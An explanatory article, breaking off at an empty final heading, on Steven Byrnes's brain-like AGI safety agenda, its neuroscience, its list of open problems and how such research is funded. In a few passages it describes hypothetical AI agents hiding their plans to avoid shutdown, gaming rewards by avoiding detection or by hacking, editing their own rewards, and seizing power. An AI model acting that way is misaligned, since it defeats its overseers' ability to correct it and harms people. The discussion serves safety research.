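# Uptake and funding of the brain-like AGI safety research agenda

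## Brain-like AGI safety and how alignment research is paid for

Brain-like AGI safety is a research programme about a type of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does not yet exist, one that would learn and make choices by principles similar to those of the human brain. AGI here means an AI that can do the full range of cognitive work people do, including working out new things on its own. The programme is part of alignment research, which tries to make an AI system's goals and motivations match what its makers intend or would endorse. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and now a research fellow at Astera, a foundation in California, set out the programme in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen blog posts that he has revised as recently as 2026. Very few people have joined him. Over the same years, alignment research as a whole developed around language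 models, the systems behind today's leading AI products. Developers first train these models to predict text, then train them further.

Byrnes regards the work as contingency planning and does not recommend that anyone build a brain-like AGI. He has written that he wishes researchers everywhere would stop working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms until safety research is much further along.

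### What counts as brain-like

In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the opening post of the series, Byrnes describes a future in which researchers write code using the same algorithmic ingredients that give people common sense and the ability to figure things out. They might find those ingredients by reverse-engineering the brain or reinvent them without studying it. Either route fits his scenario, as long as the program can do the intelligent things people do, and for the same underlying reasons.

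Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to look much like a current machine-learning project, in which people write the code for a few learning algorithms and those algorithms build an enormous trained model from experience. It need not simulate neurons or be conscious, and it is not a software copy of a particular person's brain. Developers would probably leave out whatever parts of the brain they could. Some people born without a cerebellum, the large structure at the back of the brain, hold jobs and live independently, so general intelligence apparently does not require one.

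Byrnes sorts possible AGI designs into brain-like ones, "prosaic" ones that use methods much like today's deep learning, and everything else, and he wants people to prepare for each. He points out that someone guessing at the future of flight in 1870 could reasonably have said "like birds", "like airships" or "like neither", and each guess would have been partly right. He thinks the chance that AGI will be brain-like enough for his series to be very relevant is well above one half, and he expects language-model methods to stall before they reach AGI. The case for contingency planning would hold at lower odds, as long as the scenario is plausible.

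### How the parts work together

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a reward function scores what happens, and the agent shifts towards whatever scores well. In the model-based kind, the agent also learns a model of the world and plans with it. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) more specifically describes a brain-like AGI as, for safety purposes, more or less an "actor-critic" agent. One learned component proposes what to do, and another, the critic, estimates how well it will turn out.

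Suppose a child jumps into a cold lake. Innate circuits respond to the cold with a negative reward. The child's world-model, which learns by predicting what comes next and adjusting when the prediction fails, learns that jumping in leads to being wet and that being wet leads to being cold. The critic learns to assign a low value to the thought of being in that lake. A week later, the child stands on the jetty and considers jumping again. The world-model predicts the consequences, the critic assigns the plan a low value, and the child does something else. The child made this decision without feeling the cold water again, based on a learned prediction and a learned valuation, though the valuation came from an innate reaction.

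Some of this has good experimental backing. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic magazine essay on Byrnes's theory, notes that certain dopamine neurons behave much like a signal of reward-prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. When a reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) asked Byrnes whether the whole brain deserves the label "reinforcement learning", he called it controversial and said that much of the controversy concerns how broadly to define the term. The brain fits the older sense from psychology, in which behaviour that brings good results tends to recur, but it does not run any algorithm that AI researchers now publish under that name.

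### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that have to learn their jobs within a lifetime and parts that can do them from birth. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, he calls the first group the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and he estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. In the lake example, the world-model and the critic are in the Learning Subsystem, and the dislike of cold comes from the Steering Subsystem.

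He describes the Learning Subsystem as "learning from scratch", meaning that its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning. A neural network with random starting weights fits this definition, and so does a blank flash drive. Genes still matter a great deal on this view because they fix the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning, but they do not supply the learned content.

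The Steering Subsystem holds innate routines, such as the muscle contractions in vomiting and the body's response to running short of food. It also sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem, which is how broadly similar cortexes can produce a squirrel that buries nuts and a person who cares about status. To do this, it needs its own senses. For example, mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Evolution could not have attached that reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genome cannot specify in advance which of its neurons, if any, will come to represent such a shape. Mice have a separate detector in the brainstem, connected directly to the circuit for running away.

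Social feelings are harder to explain this way. The hypothalamus contains no representation of a colleague or a debt, yet people feel shame in front of colleagues and lie awake over debts. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, each learn to predict one Steering Subsystem reaction from what the cortex is representing. The essay in Asterisk uses laughter as its example. Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo, which combine a hint of danger with a safe setting. A Thought Assessor that has learned to predict this reaction can later respond to a joke or a nervous moment, although no innate circuit could recognize either.

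### How well the neuroscience stands up

Byrnes reports that a few neuroscientists agree with him about learning from scratch, a few disagree, and the vast majority seem never to have considered the hypothesis. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post, lists as a supporter the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who has explicitly endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. It lists as opponents evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind comes with specialised innate modules, and researchers who think evolution "pretrains" the cortex so that it is useful from the start. Much of this is Byrnes's estimate of what people would say if asked.

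The evidence is suggestive and mostly indirect. If the cortex is useless at birth, anything useful that a newborn does must come from somewhere else. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who find no cortical control of eye, face, head and limb movements at birth. He also concedes that newborn studies are easy to misinterpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and a three-month-old has had some four million waking seconds to learn.

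Another argument concerns the cerebellum's roughly 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals together. A genome of less than one gigabyte could hardly specify all their connections, so the fine wiring is probably random, and any circuit that receives its output has to learn how to use it. Comparable cells in genetically identical fruit flies do have different connections, but Byrnes says he is not sure whether the same is true in vertebrates.

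His main reason for believing the hypothesis is that he has spent years using it to explain facts of psychology and has kept finding explanations that satisfy him. An outsider should give this less weight than he does, because he is judging his own explanations. The essay in Asterisk also cites a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types lies in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if those regions hold a large stock of separate instincts, but it does not show whether the cortex starts out empty. The essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and suggests that proper tests would need very large brain-mapping projects.

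### Why somebody has to choose the reward function

Evolution supplied the human reward function, but a programmer would have to write one for a brain-like AGI, and no neutral default exists. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a reinforcement-learning program that mastered board games. Such a program gets steadily better at winning Othello if it is rewarded for winning, but becomes an expert at losing if the plus and minus signs in its reward are swapped. If the reward were always zero, an agent of this type would produce random outputs forever.

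Some innate drives, such as curiosity, are probably necessary for intelligence. Byrnes argues that compassion and the other social instincts are not, because high-functioning sociopaths can understand the world, do science and carry out elaborate plans. A developer in a hurry could therefore leave the social instincts out, and would have to, because nobody knows how to code them. The developer would more likely reward something easy to measure, such as a bank balance. This would work while the system was weak, but a more capable system might find that it could also raise the balance by borrowing or hacking, and it would have no reason to care who got hurt.

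Even a well-intended reward function can teach the wrong lesson. A negative reward for lying can respond only to lies that the function detects, so in practice the agent is penalised for getting caught. Developers of today's reinforcement-learning agents handle such problems by watching what the agent does, switching it off, adjusting the reward and starting again. Byrnes expects this routine to keep working for a good while and then fail suddenly, once an agent plans well enough to foresee the shutdown and hide what it is doing (*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, 2026). Critics reply that reinforcement learning never makes an agent a perfect maximiser of its reward. Byrnes accepts this in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026) but thinks it changes little, because an agent with muddled or mixed goals is still dangerous if concern for people is not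 among them.

Developers of a language model apply rewards only after the model has learned from a huge amount of human writing and can already produce the sort of thing a helpful person would say. Their later training adjusts behaviour that, in a sense, came from people. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning accounts for all the competent behaviour of a brain-like AGI, whereas a language model's competence comes largely from imitation. Byrnes was still defending this view in July 2026, in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. One reader there summed up part of his case by saying that a model that imitates can learn something from every token, or fragment of text, while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to learn anything new.

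People disagree about how much the safety problems of brain-like AGI and language models overlap. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that imitation gives a language model only a range of potential behaviours, and that reinforcement learning then selects among them and so is responsible for most of the model's alignment. If so, research on reward functions is somewhat useful to people who work on language models. Byrnes sees hardly any overlap between the two safety problems, and in his view a researcher who takes up brain-like AGI safety is largely leaving the mainstream of the field.

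### Two routes to a safe system

Byrnes sees two broad ways a brain-like AGI might turn out well. In what he calls "controlled AGI", the designers decide what the system should try to do, such as design a better solar cell without disastrous side effects, or do what its user asks. They then use the reward function, inspection of the system's internals and any other tool they have to give it that goal. In "social-instinct AGI", researchers would work out which innate circuits underlie human compassion and respect for norms and build them into the machine, while removing or weakening those behind spite and the lust for power. The designers would not know exactly what such an AGI wanted, and would rely instead on their knowledge of how it came to want things.

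Humans, at their best, are a working example of the social-instinct route, while there is no natural example of a controlled AGI. But an AGI would probably have no human body or ordinary childhood, and its copy of the instincts would be incomplete. Its designers therefore could not assume it would behave like a person, and would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral feeling. A loving upbringing would not be enough without the instincts. People have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees as family members, sometimes with severe injuries as a result. Byrnes would pursue both routes for now, since research on each might produce ideas for the other and nobody knows whether either will succeed.

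### Who pays for alignment research

A company could not sell any of this work, so it has to be funded for other reasons. Foundations employ professional staff to spend the money of one or a few rich donors. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest in this field. Regranting funds collect money from donors and pass it on, usually in smaller amounts. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks and has supported many individual alignment researchers. Governments fund research through research councils and specialised bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. AI companies mostly pay the salaries of their own alignment teams, which have an obvious reason to study the models their employer is about to release.

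Byrnes wrote the first version of his series with help from a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a random draw decides which of them directs the whole sum. Astera supported the later revisions.

Researchers can get funding through individual grants or requests for proposals. For an individual grant, the applicant proposes a project, often asking for little more than some months' salary, and the funder decides whether to fund it. For a request for proposals, the funder first publishes a description of the research it wants, usually with a budget and a deadline, and then chooses among the applications. Longview Philanthropy, for example, has issued a request for proposals for research and applied work on digital minds.

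The difference matters in practice for a small subject. A funder that accepts applications on any topic can support brain-like AGI safety only if someone already wants to work on it and applies. A request for proposals can attract people who had never thought of the subject, if the funder lists it. If the list covers only language models, a good proposal about the hypothalamus may not be eligible.

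## What the agenda's author asked researchers and funders for

The closing post of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes open problems that came up in the series, for people who might work on them or fund the work. Byrnes gives each problem a priority score out of five stars, based on how enthusiastic he is about it. The 2022 version had seven problems, and a revision in January 2026 brought the total to eight. He does not think the list is complete.

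He groups the problems by how they would look to an outsider. Some look like ordinary neuroscience, some look like ordinary computer science, and the rest make sense only to people willing to talk about AGI. A researcher whose boss or tenure committee thinks AGI safety is stupid can avoid the last group.

| Programme | What it looks like | Score | What a project would try to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
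| Checking the neuroscience | Neuroscience | 3 | A careful review of the series' claims about the brain |
| Reverse-engineering social instincts | Neuroscience | 5 | An account of the innate circuits behind compassion and norm-following |
| Human-readable world-model | Computer science | 3 | A huge open-source body of knowledge that people can inspect |
| Secure test environment | Computer science | 3 | An easy-to-use sandbox for young AGIs |
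| Reward function design (added in 2026) | Computer science | 4, or 5 if aimed at alignment | New kinds of reward function |
| Edge cases of learned concepts | AGI research | 5 | A sound way for an AGI to apply a concept to unfamiliar cases |
| Proofs about learned world-models | AGI research | 5 | Theorems about what the entries in a world-model mean |
| The whole problem | AGI research | 5 | A complete plan for a safe system |

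### Work for neuroscientists

Byrnes calls one programme "Is Steve full of crap when he talks about neuroscience?" Six of the fifteen posts contain bold claims about how the brain works, and he says that if they are wrong, readers should throw out the rest of the series too. He knows of no careful, well-researched analysis of those claims. The project would be to write one, and most of the work would probably be reading. Its three-star rating seems low, given how much of the series depends on those claims. A funder with no prior commitment to the theory might reasonably pay for this first, because a clear negative result would save the cost of several other programmes.

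Byrnes gives five stars to reverse-engineering human social instincts, which the social-instinct route depends on. He expects each innate circuit to be a fairly simple function from inputs to outputs. Researchers would work out what those functions are and how a lifetime of learning turns them into moral thoughts and feelings.

Byrnes's impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how rewards change the brain and practically none directly about what the reward function is. They can study the effects of rewards without knowing much about what the brain finds rewarding. They need only one thing that rats like, such as cheese, and one that rats dislike, such as an electric shock.

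When a reader asked how anyone would find out, Byrnes replied that he didn't know yet. He suggested armchair theorising, assessing existing theories and data, and running new experiments. For instance, a detailed wiring map of one cluster of cells in the hypothalamus might provide a useful hint. He thought academic groups were best placed to do the experiments, but hoped the other work did not require a neuroscience PhD, since he doesn't have one.

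Some evidence suggests the circuits can be found. Researchers have located small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression, and others that orchestrate parenting and sociability. Byrnes cites this work in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* and expects the same to hold in humans. He cites it to argue against the idea, which he had heard from a senior AI safety funder, that people's desire for friendship or justice comes purely from reason. Anyone who believed that would see little reason to fund research on the hypothalamus.

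### Tools for whoever builds the system

A brain-like AGI would build its own world-model and keep adding to it. Byrnes expects this model to contain terabytes of unlabelled information, including concepts that no human has thought of. To help people understand it, he would like them to build the biggest and best open-source, human-readable world-model they can. He once proposed buying Cyc, a decades-old project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form computers can use, though he would be just as happy if machine learning could produce a better model more cheaply. He gives the programme three stars because he sees perhaps a 50% chance that it would make little difference. AGI programmers might not use such a model, or an excellent one might help them only slightly more than a mediocre one.

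In the 2026 revision, Byrnes replied to people who had told him that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, will make brain-like AGI safe. He argued that some entries in a world-model may be impossible to describe, such as the thousands of unspoken habits that make a salesperson charming. Even if careful study could explain one entry, millions would remain. The AGI would also keep learning, so its developers would have to pause it repeatedly to inspect it again, and a less careful company could overtake them by letting its own system run without pauses. A human-readable world-model might make individual entries easier to interpret, but it would not remove this competitive pressure.

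The secure test environment is for an AGI at the start of its learning. At best the system would act erratically, and at worst it would make dangerous plans while its developers were still trying to shape its motives, so they would want to keep it off the internet during this period. Byrnes gives the programme three stars mostly because he does not know the subject well and is uncomfortable championing it. Researchers in AI control, who look for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, want similar sandboxes for their own reasons.

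A sandbox is of limited use for a system that never stops learning. Byrnes compares it to a childhood home, where parents can often shape a child's behaviour, but the grown child may develop quite different habits after some years in a distant city. He expects an AGI that has spent a long time in the real world to behave in whatever way suits its reward function and surroundings, regardless of what its developers taught it at the beginning. Good behaviour in the sandbox would therefore be weak evidence of how the system would behave later.

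### Problems that only an AGI researcher would have

Developers might make an AGI want to be honest or helpful by teaching it the concept with labelled examples and then attaching rewards to that concept. Some people come to want to be rock stars through the same process, after learning from examples what a rock star is. But a concept consists of many associations that usually go together and sometimes conflict. For example, Byrnes asks whether it is helpful to talk a religious fundamentalist out of believing in a false god. Doing so fits some of what people mean by "helpful" and conflicts with the rest.

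The aim of research on edge cases would be to find a principled way for an AGI to refine its concepts, one that its designers would endorse. Byrnes has no great ideas about how to do this, but he gives it five stars because a solution would be real progress towards controlled AGI, the approach in which designers decide what the system should want. One company, Aligned AI, has worked on something similar under the name "concept extrapolation".

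The programme on proofs is even more ambitious. A brain-like AGI's goals would refer to things in its world-model, so proving a theorem about them would first require proving something about what the entries in that model mean. The model would be enormous and keep changing. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to produce such a proof and that it may be intractable, but success would give people complete confidence that they understood what the AGI was trying to do. He sees loosely related work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and among researchers on "natural abstractions", who study whether different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. He is not yet convinced that any of this work offers a complete path to alignment.

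"Solving the whole problem" means fitting everything together. Byrnes's sketches of a safe system lack a good plan for training data and don't cover how to run tests in a sandbox. He thinks many design choices are too interdependent to divide into separate projects. In practice, a funder could support this work only by paying someone's salary and trusting that person's judgement.

Byrnes's star ratings are a poor guide to value for money because they combine how much a solution would matter, how likely one is, and how well he knows the subject. He gives proofs the top rating even though they may be impossible, and he rates the sandbox lower partly because he is not an expert on sandboxes.

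### The call for a field of reward function design

The programme Byrnes added in 2026 came out of a short talk, which he published as *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably contain a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest will be about how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience.

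He wants a field that draws on biology, develops new ideas in AI and aims at alignment. Its researchers would look for a reward function that produces an AGI with genuine concern for human welfare, or find out that none exists. He credits Yann LeCun, Jeff Hawkins, and David Silver and Richard Sutton, prominent advocates of AI that learns in roughly this way, with at least proposing an answer. He considers their proposals "fundamentally doomed", but says that most researchers in the area have not proposed any answer.

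Part of his argument is that AI research will eventually return to reinforcement-learning agents, because humans are such agents and learn so well. He says a person can learn to drive in about a week with little instruction, whereas teaching a machine took dozens of experts, fifteen years and $5 billion. Readers objected that a learner driver has already had years of practice at seeing and moving, and that engineers have spent over a century redesigning roads to suit human drivers. They are right about the example, but the call for research does not depend on it, because if an AGI did learn mainly from rewards, its reward function would matter however quickly it learned.

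Another reader pointed out that alignment researchers who work on language models have no such field either. Most of them examine how a few existing training schemes behave, and few try out different reward functions. Programmers have already used some ideas, such as a curiosity drive, which rewards novelty, and reward shaping, which gives extra rewards along the way to a goal. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine tries to infer what people want by watching what they do. When a reader asked how his proposal related to this method, Byrnes replied that the method belonged in the field, along with curiosity drives and reward shaping. He hopes for dozens more such ideas.

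Byrnes's companion post *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives a better sense of what people in this field would think about. Almost all published reward functions depend only on an agent's outward behaviour or on the state of the world. Byrnes calls these "behaviorist", and they include the penalty for lying that in practice punishes only getting caught. Human rewards seem to work differently. Someone who realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment feels pleased at once, although nothing outside their head has changed. To copy this in a machine, a programmer would need a reward function that depends on some of the agent's thoughts.

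Byrnes uses a spider to explain how the brain might do this. Evolution could build a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not one that directly detects a spider someone merely believes is under the bed. If only the visible spider were unpleasant, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. In his account, the Thought Assessors respond to thoughts that resemble seeing a spider, so believing one is there also triggers a real negative reward. He thinks something similar explains why people feel for a friend who is suffering far away.

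Another difficulty is deciding how closely an agent's desires should follow its reward function. If they follow it too closely, the agent exploits every flaw in the function. An AI rewarded for human approval might kidnap people's families to get that approval. Developers could stop adjusting the agent's desires at some point, but the agent would then have to apply what it had learned to unfamiliar situations, and the problem of edge cases would return. People also depart from their own reward functions. Many refuse an addictive drug they would find rewarding, and some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible for the person, but a programmer would worry about an agent that edited its own rewards.

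Byrnes also distinguishes desires about how the world ends up from desires about what happens along the way. He imagines an AI that chooses plans based on both whether they will lead to many paperclips and whether humans will remain in control. It would reject a plan to seize power and hand it back later, which an AI that cared only about who was in control at the end could accept.

The agenda's author presents these ideas as tools for thinking and says he has not yet worked out how to combine them into a single account. Funding the programme now would mostly support early theory.

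### What changed between 2022 and 2026

Byrnes's priorities changed little before 2026, according to the changelog for the closing post. He updated links and descriptions in 2024, added a pointer to other people's work on neuroscience and AI safety in 2025, and added the eighth programme in 2026. The changelog lists no dropped problems or altered scores.

In his annual review, *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes described the theme of 2025 as "trying to solve the technical alignment problem" and said that the main threat he worries about had not changed since 2019. Most of the ideas in the companion post come from that year's work. The new programme is the computer-science counterpart of his older one on social instincts. He thinks AI researchers do not yet have the theoretical language to explain how those instincts work, so progress in neuroscience alone would leave a programmer unsure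 what code to write.

His aims look much the same as in 2022, but his requests are now closer to engineering. He still gives reverse-engineering social instincts five stars, and he now also asks for people who could turn the answer into code. The extra star for ideas that bear on alignment is consistent with unchanged aims, since a better curiosity drive might make an agent more capable without making it any kinder. The new request also gives machine-learning researchers a way into the agenda that does not start with the hypothalamus.

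### The request to funders

When Byrnes finished the series in 2022, he said he would be delighted to flesh out the seven problems with potential researchers and funders, and with people who thought the problems were stupid or counterproductive. In the 2026 text, he says that at least some of the eight problems it lists could, "with some work", become specific, funded requests for proposals, and he invites anyone who could help to email him. He does not give a budget, team size or deadline for any of them.

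The list does not name anyone to run its research programmes. Byrnes says he is happy to collaborate and correspond but is not currently interested in hiring or supervising people. To turn the list into a call for proposals, a foundation would have to choose a programme, decide what would count as success, and find reviewers and someone to lead the work. Most of this remained to be done four years after Byrnes first published the list.

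### How much money there was

Byrnes estimates global funding for AGI safety at about $150 million a year, using data that run through 2024 and include the safety teams at AI companies. He says almost all of it goes to work on language models and governance. He thinks technical alignment research that is not about language models, which includes his own series, probably gets "well under 1%" of the total. That would be well under $1.5 million a year for the whole subfield, and brain-like AGI safety is only part of it.

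His total closely matches the figures in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of grants updated in January 2025. It lists $111.2 million from funders in 2024, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. It adds about $32 million a year for the safety teams of four companies, for a total of about $143 million. The company figure is a rough estimate, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. The compiler multiplied the number of safety researchers by their average pay, then doubled the result to cover other costs.

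According to the same survey, AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, averaged $1.67 million up to 2023. One average grant would have been more than the $1.5 million a year for all the technical alignment work that Byrnes had in mind.

All these figures depend on what counts as safety research. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* includes work on reducing risks from advanced AI and leaves out subjects such as privacy, fairness and disinformation. It gives no general figure for universities but cites one rough estimate that they contribute as much as the effective altruism movement, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many of the field's donors.

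At one extreme, Byrnes says, some people would count everything Anthropic spends, which he puts at $5 billion a year and rising, as AGI safety funding. His subfield's share would then be below 0.03%. Others believe that the AI companies are making the danger worse and that only a few scattered researchers are making real progress. If they counted only those researchers, the total would be a small fraction of $150 million, and work outside language models could make up a large part of it. Byrnes declines to take sides. His percentage is an informed guess, and he lists no grants to support it.

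The total is also out of date. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, reports that Coefficient Giving alone gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. Part of the jump from $63.6 million may come from different ways of counting, because the bulletin adds up all the public grants from two of the foundation's funds. Even so, there is clearly much more money than in 2024. One per cent of $1 billion would be $10 million, but nobody has shown that work outside language models kept its small share as the total grew.

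### Whether a good idea could find funding

Byrnes describes his subfield as small "but not saturated". He thinks funders and people with good ideas have a decent chance of finding each other. On this view, the subfield receives little money mainly because few people ask for it. That is plausible, but he doesn't say how many people applied or how many were turned away, and he may be hearing from the ones who succeeded. One commenter on *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* argued that even a shortage of talent calls for more money, because somebody has to pay to find and train people.

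Byrnes advises researchers to look for funders who care about AGI safety. A government science agency might fund useful work, but the applicant would have to design a project that also satisfied the agency. Byrnes explored such compromises early on, and says he "dramatically underestimated" how bad they were, even though people had warned him. He ended up writing about AGI safety in his spare time, around a full-time job and two young children, and believes this did far more good than working every day on the best compromise available to him. He would give the same warning about compromise to someone trying to please a thesis committee or build an impressive CV.

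This advice comes from the experience of one theorist, who needed little more than time to read and write. A laboratory would find it harder to follow. Byrnes wants academic groups to run the experiments on social instincts, but many of them depend on the conventional funders he warns against. Unless a safety-minded donor pays for the equipment and staff, these groups may have to compromise or leave the experiments undone.

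He is more encouraging to individuals. He says funders understand that better pay attracts better people and that researchers have mortgages and childcare costs, although nobody should expect a technology company's salary. He also says the field is young enough that a newcomer can reach its frontier much faster than in particle physics. He discussed the subject for a wider audience in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, which also covered how people can contribute.

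Byrnes says people interested in brain-like AGI safety do "not really" have a gathering place of their own, and he is not sure they should, because the subject overlaps so much with other safety research. He points newcomers to a neuroscience and psychology channel on a general AI safety forum, and to papers by a scattered group of researchers that includes Kaj Sotala, Seth Herd and Patrick Mineault. This may suit someone who already knows what to work on, but a funder with a call for proposals would have no obvious place to advertise it.

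The moderators of LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, selected the closing post for special attention and praised its roadmap for further work. One commenter called for a "push for funding" to reverse-engineer social instincts. Another had just teamed up with two other readers to simulate instinct-guided learning in a toy world, work that became the aintelope project. He thought they would need money to run larger neural networks and asked how to apply for it.

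## Steven Byrnes's own funding since 2021 and what it produced

Byrnes began blogging about AGI safety in 2019, unpaid, while working as a physicist at Draper, a non-profit research laboratory. In March 2021 he switched to safety research full time. A single donor, Beth Barnes, funded him at first, and Astera has funded him since August 2022.

### A grant from a lottery winner

Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, had money to give away because she had won a donor lottery. *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* (SamDeere, 2019) describes how donors could pay into a pool of either $100,000 or $500,000 for a chance of winning proportional to their contribution. Someone who gave $5,000 to the larger pool had a 1% chance of deciding where the whole $500,000 went, so on average they still directed $5,000. But a winner had enough money to justify spending weeks looking for good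 grants, and the other donors could skip the search. If donations did not fill the pool, a guarantor covered the rest.

The winner only recommended grants, which the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind the lottery, had to approve. The Centre warned that it would probably be reluctant to approve riskier grants and offered to help winners set up a separate charitable account if they wanted more freedom.

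Barnes won the $500,000 pool in early 2020. Byrnes's one-year grant probably came from it, since he thanked both her and the lottery programme when he announced the grant. He did not say how much he received or why she chose him. Another researcher welcomed him in a reply to the "small family of people funded by Beth", so he probably received only part of the pool.

Byrnes wrote that the grant came "out of the blue". He planned to study what algorithm the human brain runs and apply what he learned to AGI safety. Barnes could approve the grant alone, whereas a committee might have hesitated to fund a physicist whose main qualification was a blog. The fifteen-post series of 2022 came from the work she funded.

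### A fellowship at Astera

In his annual reviews, Byrnes thanks Astera and its founder, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, for supporting him since August 2022. Astera says it typically supports its fellows for several years so that they can pursue their projects with "maximum autonomy". It does not publish what it pays them. Its other listed fellows are Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, and Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist who shares Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch.

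By August 2026, Astera had supported Byrnes for four years, and he still described himself as a research fellow there. On 4 December 2026, he published a review of the year with plans for 2027, and he was still working on the same main threat.

### Five years on one question

For most of this time, Byrnes was trying to work out how human social instincts operate. He wanted an answer written as readable pseudocode, an outline of a computer program. It had to fit everyday behaviour, make evolutionary sense and be something neurons could carry out. Byrnes recalled in his 2024 review that the question had stumped him since 2019, and for years he had only a vague idea of the answer.

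In late 2023 Byrnes guessed that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired, which gave him a specific instinct to explain. He then realized he didn't understand social status well enough and spent part of early 2024 studying it. For the rest of the year he followed leads in neuroscience, many of them dead ends. One lead became an eight-part series about how people understand their own minds. Late that year he published *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a sketch of how the brain might produce compassion, spite and the wish to be liked. It proposes that compassion and spite share a mechanism, which he had not expected.

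Byrnes felt that more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns, so in 2025 he turned to what the sketch meant for AGI. He found this much harder, because neuroscientists have already done many experiments that bear on his questions about the brain, but nobody can experiment on a brain-like AGI. In *Social drives 1* (2025) and a sequel, he also worked out what the proposed circuit would mean for everyday life. In July 2026, after four months of trying to apply these ideas directly, he published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) and said that its ideas badly needed scrutiny.

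### How an innate circuit could respond to someone else's feelings

Any theory of social instincts has to deal with what Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. The cortex learns its concepts from scratch, so they reach the rest of the brain without labels. He imagines one piece of knowledge as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute. You would react differently if Jun had said the same about Fang, although your brain builds both thoughts from the same kinds of data. The Steering Subsystem has to produce the right reaction even though it can't interpret the sentence or identify Xiu.

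Byrnes's proposed solution relies on Thought Assessors, the circuits that learn to predict innate reactions from activity in the cortex. Suppose you are having dinner with your friend Ahmed, who has just had good news. The circuit would work roughly as follows:

1. Your Steering Subsystem can tell when you are pleased, because it takes part in producing the feeling. Over the years it has used those occasions to train a Thought Assessor, which now responds to the patterns in your cortex that go with pleasure.
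2. When you think of Ahmed as pleased, your cortex uses some of the same patterns, so the Thought Assessor briefly responds. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation".
3. The circuit also has to know that you are thinking about a person. The brain has simple innate detectors for things like faces, voices and ways of walking. They train another predictor, which learns to recognise thoughts about people, including people who are not in the room.
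4. Small groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these signals with a further one that marks Ahmed as a friend or an enemy. If he is a friend, his pleasure gives you a reward and his suffering gives you a negative one. If he is an enemy, the signs are reversed.

You then learn to like plans that make Ahmed happy, just as the child in the lake example learned to dislike plans that end in cold water. The innate parts of your brain needed no information about who Ahmed is or what his news was.

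The same circuit could also make you want Ahmed to like you. Byrnes thinks it responds most strongly at moments such as when Ahmed turns and makes eye contact, when he is very often thinking about you. You would therefore be rewarded when he feels good while thinking about you. Byrnes thinks the effect is stronger for people who excite you, which would help explain why a compliment from a hero means so much.

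He gives names to four kinds of reward that this circuit could produce:

| How you regard the person | Reward from their feelings in general | Reward from their feelings about you |
|---|---|---|
| As a friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| As an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

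The theory has to explain why learning does not destroy the effect. A Thought Assessor trained on your own pleasure might gradually stop responding to Ahmed's good news, because the news brings you no pleasure. In Byrnes's account, the brainstem can influence both attention and the speed of learning, as outlined in the abstract of the preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). This influence could protect the response.

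Learning might also remove the knowledge that lets you recognise another person's pain, since recognising it is unpleasant. A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* argued that people would lose too much this way. A cybersecurity expert might need their professional knowledge to realise that someone is about to suffer. Forgetting it would spare them the unpleasant thought, but they would also lose the income and status it brings. It is easier to stop thinking about the person who is suffering, and Byrnes believes people often do this without noticing.

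### Whether the theory is right

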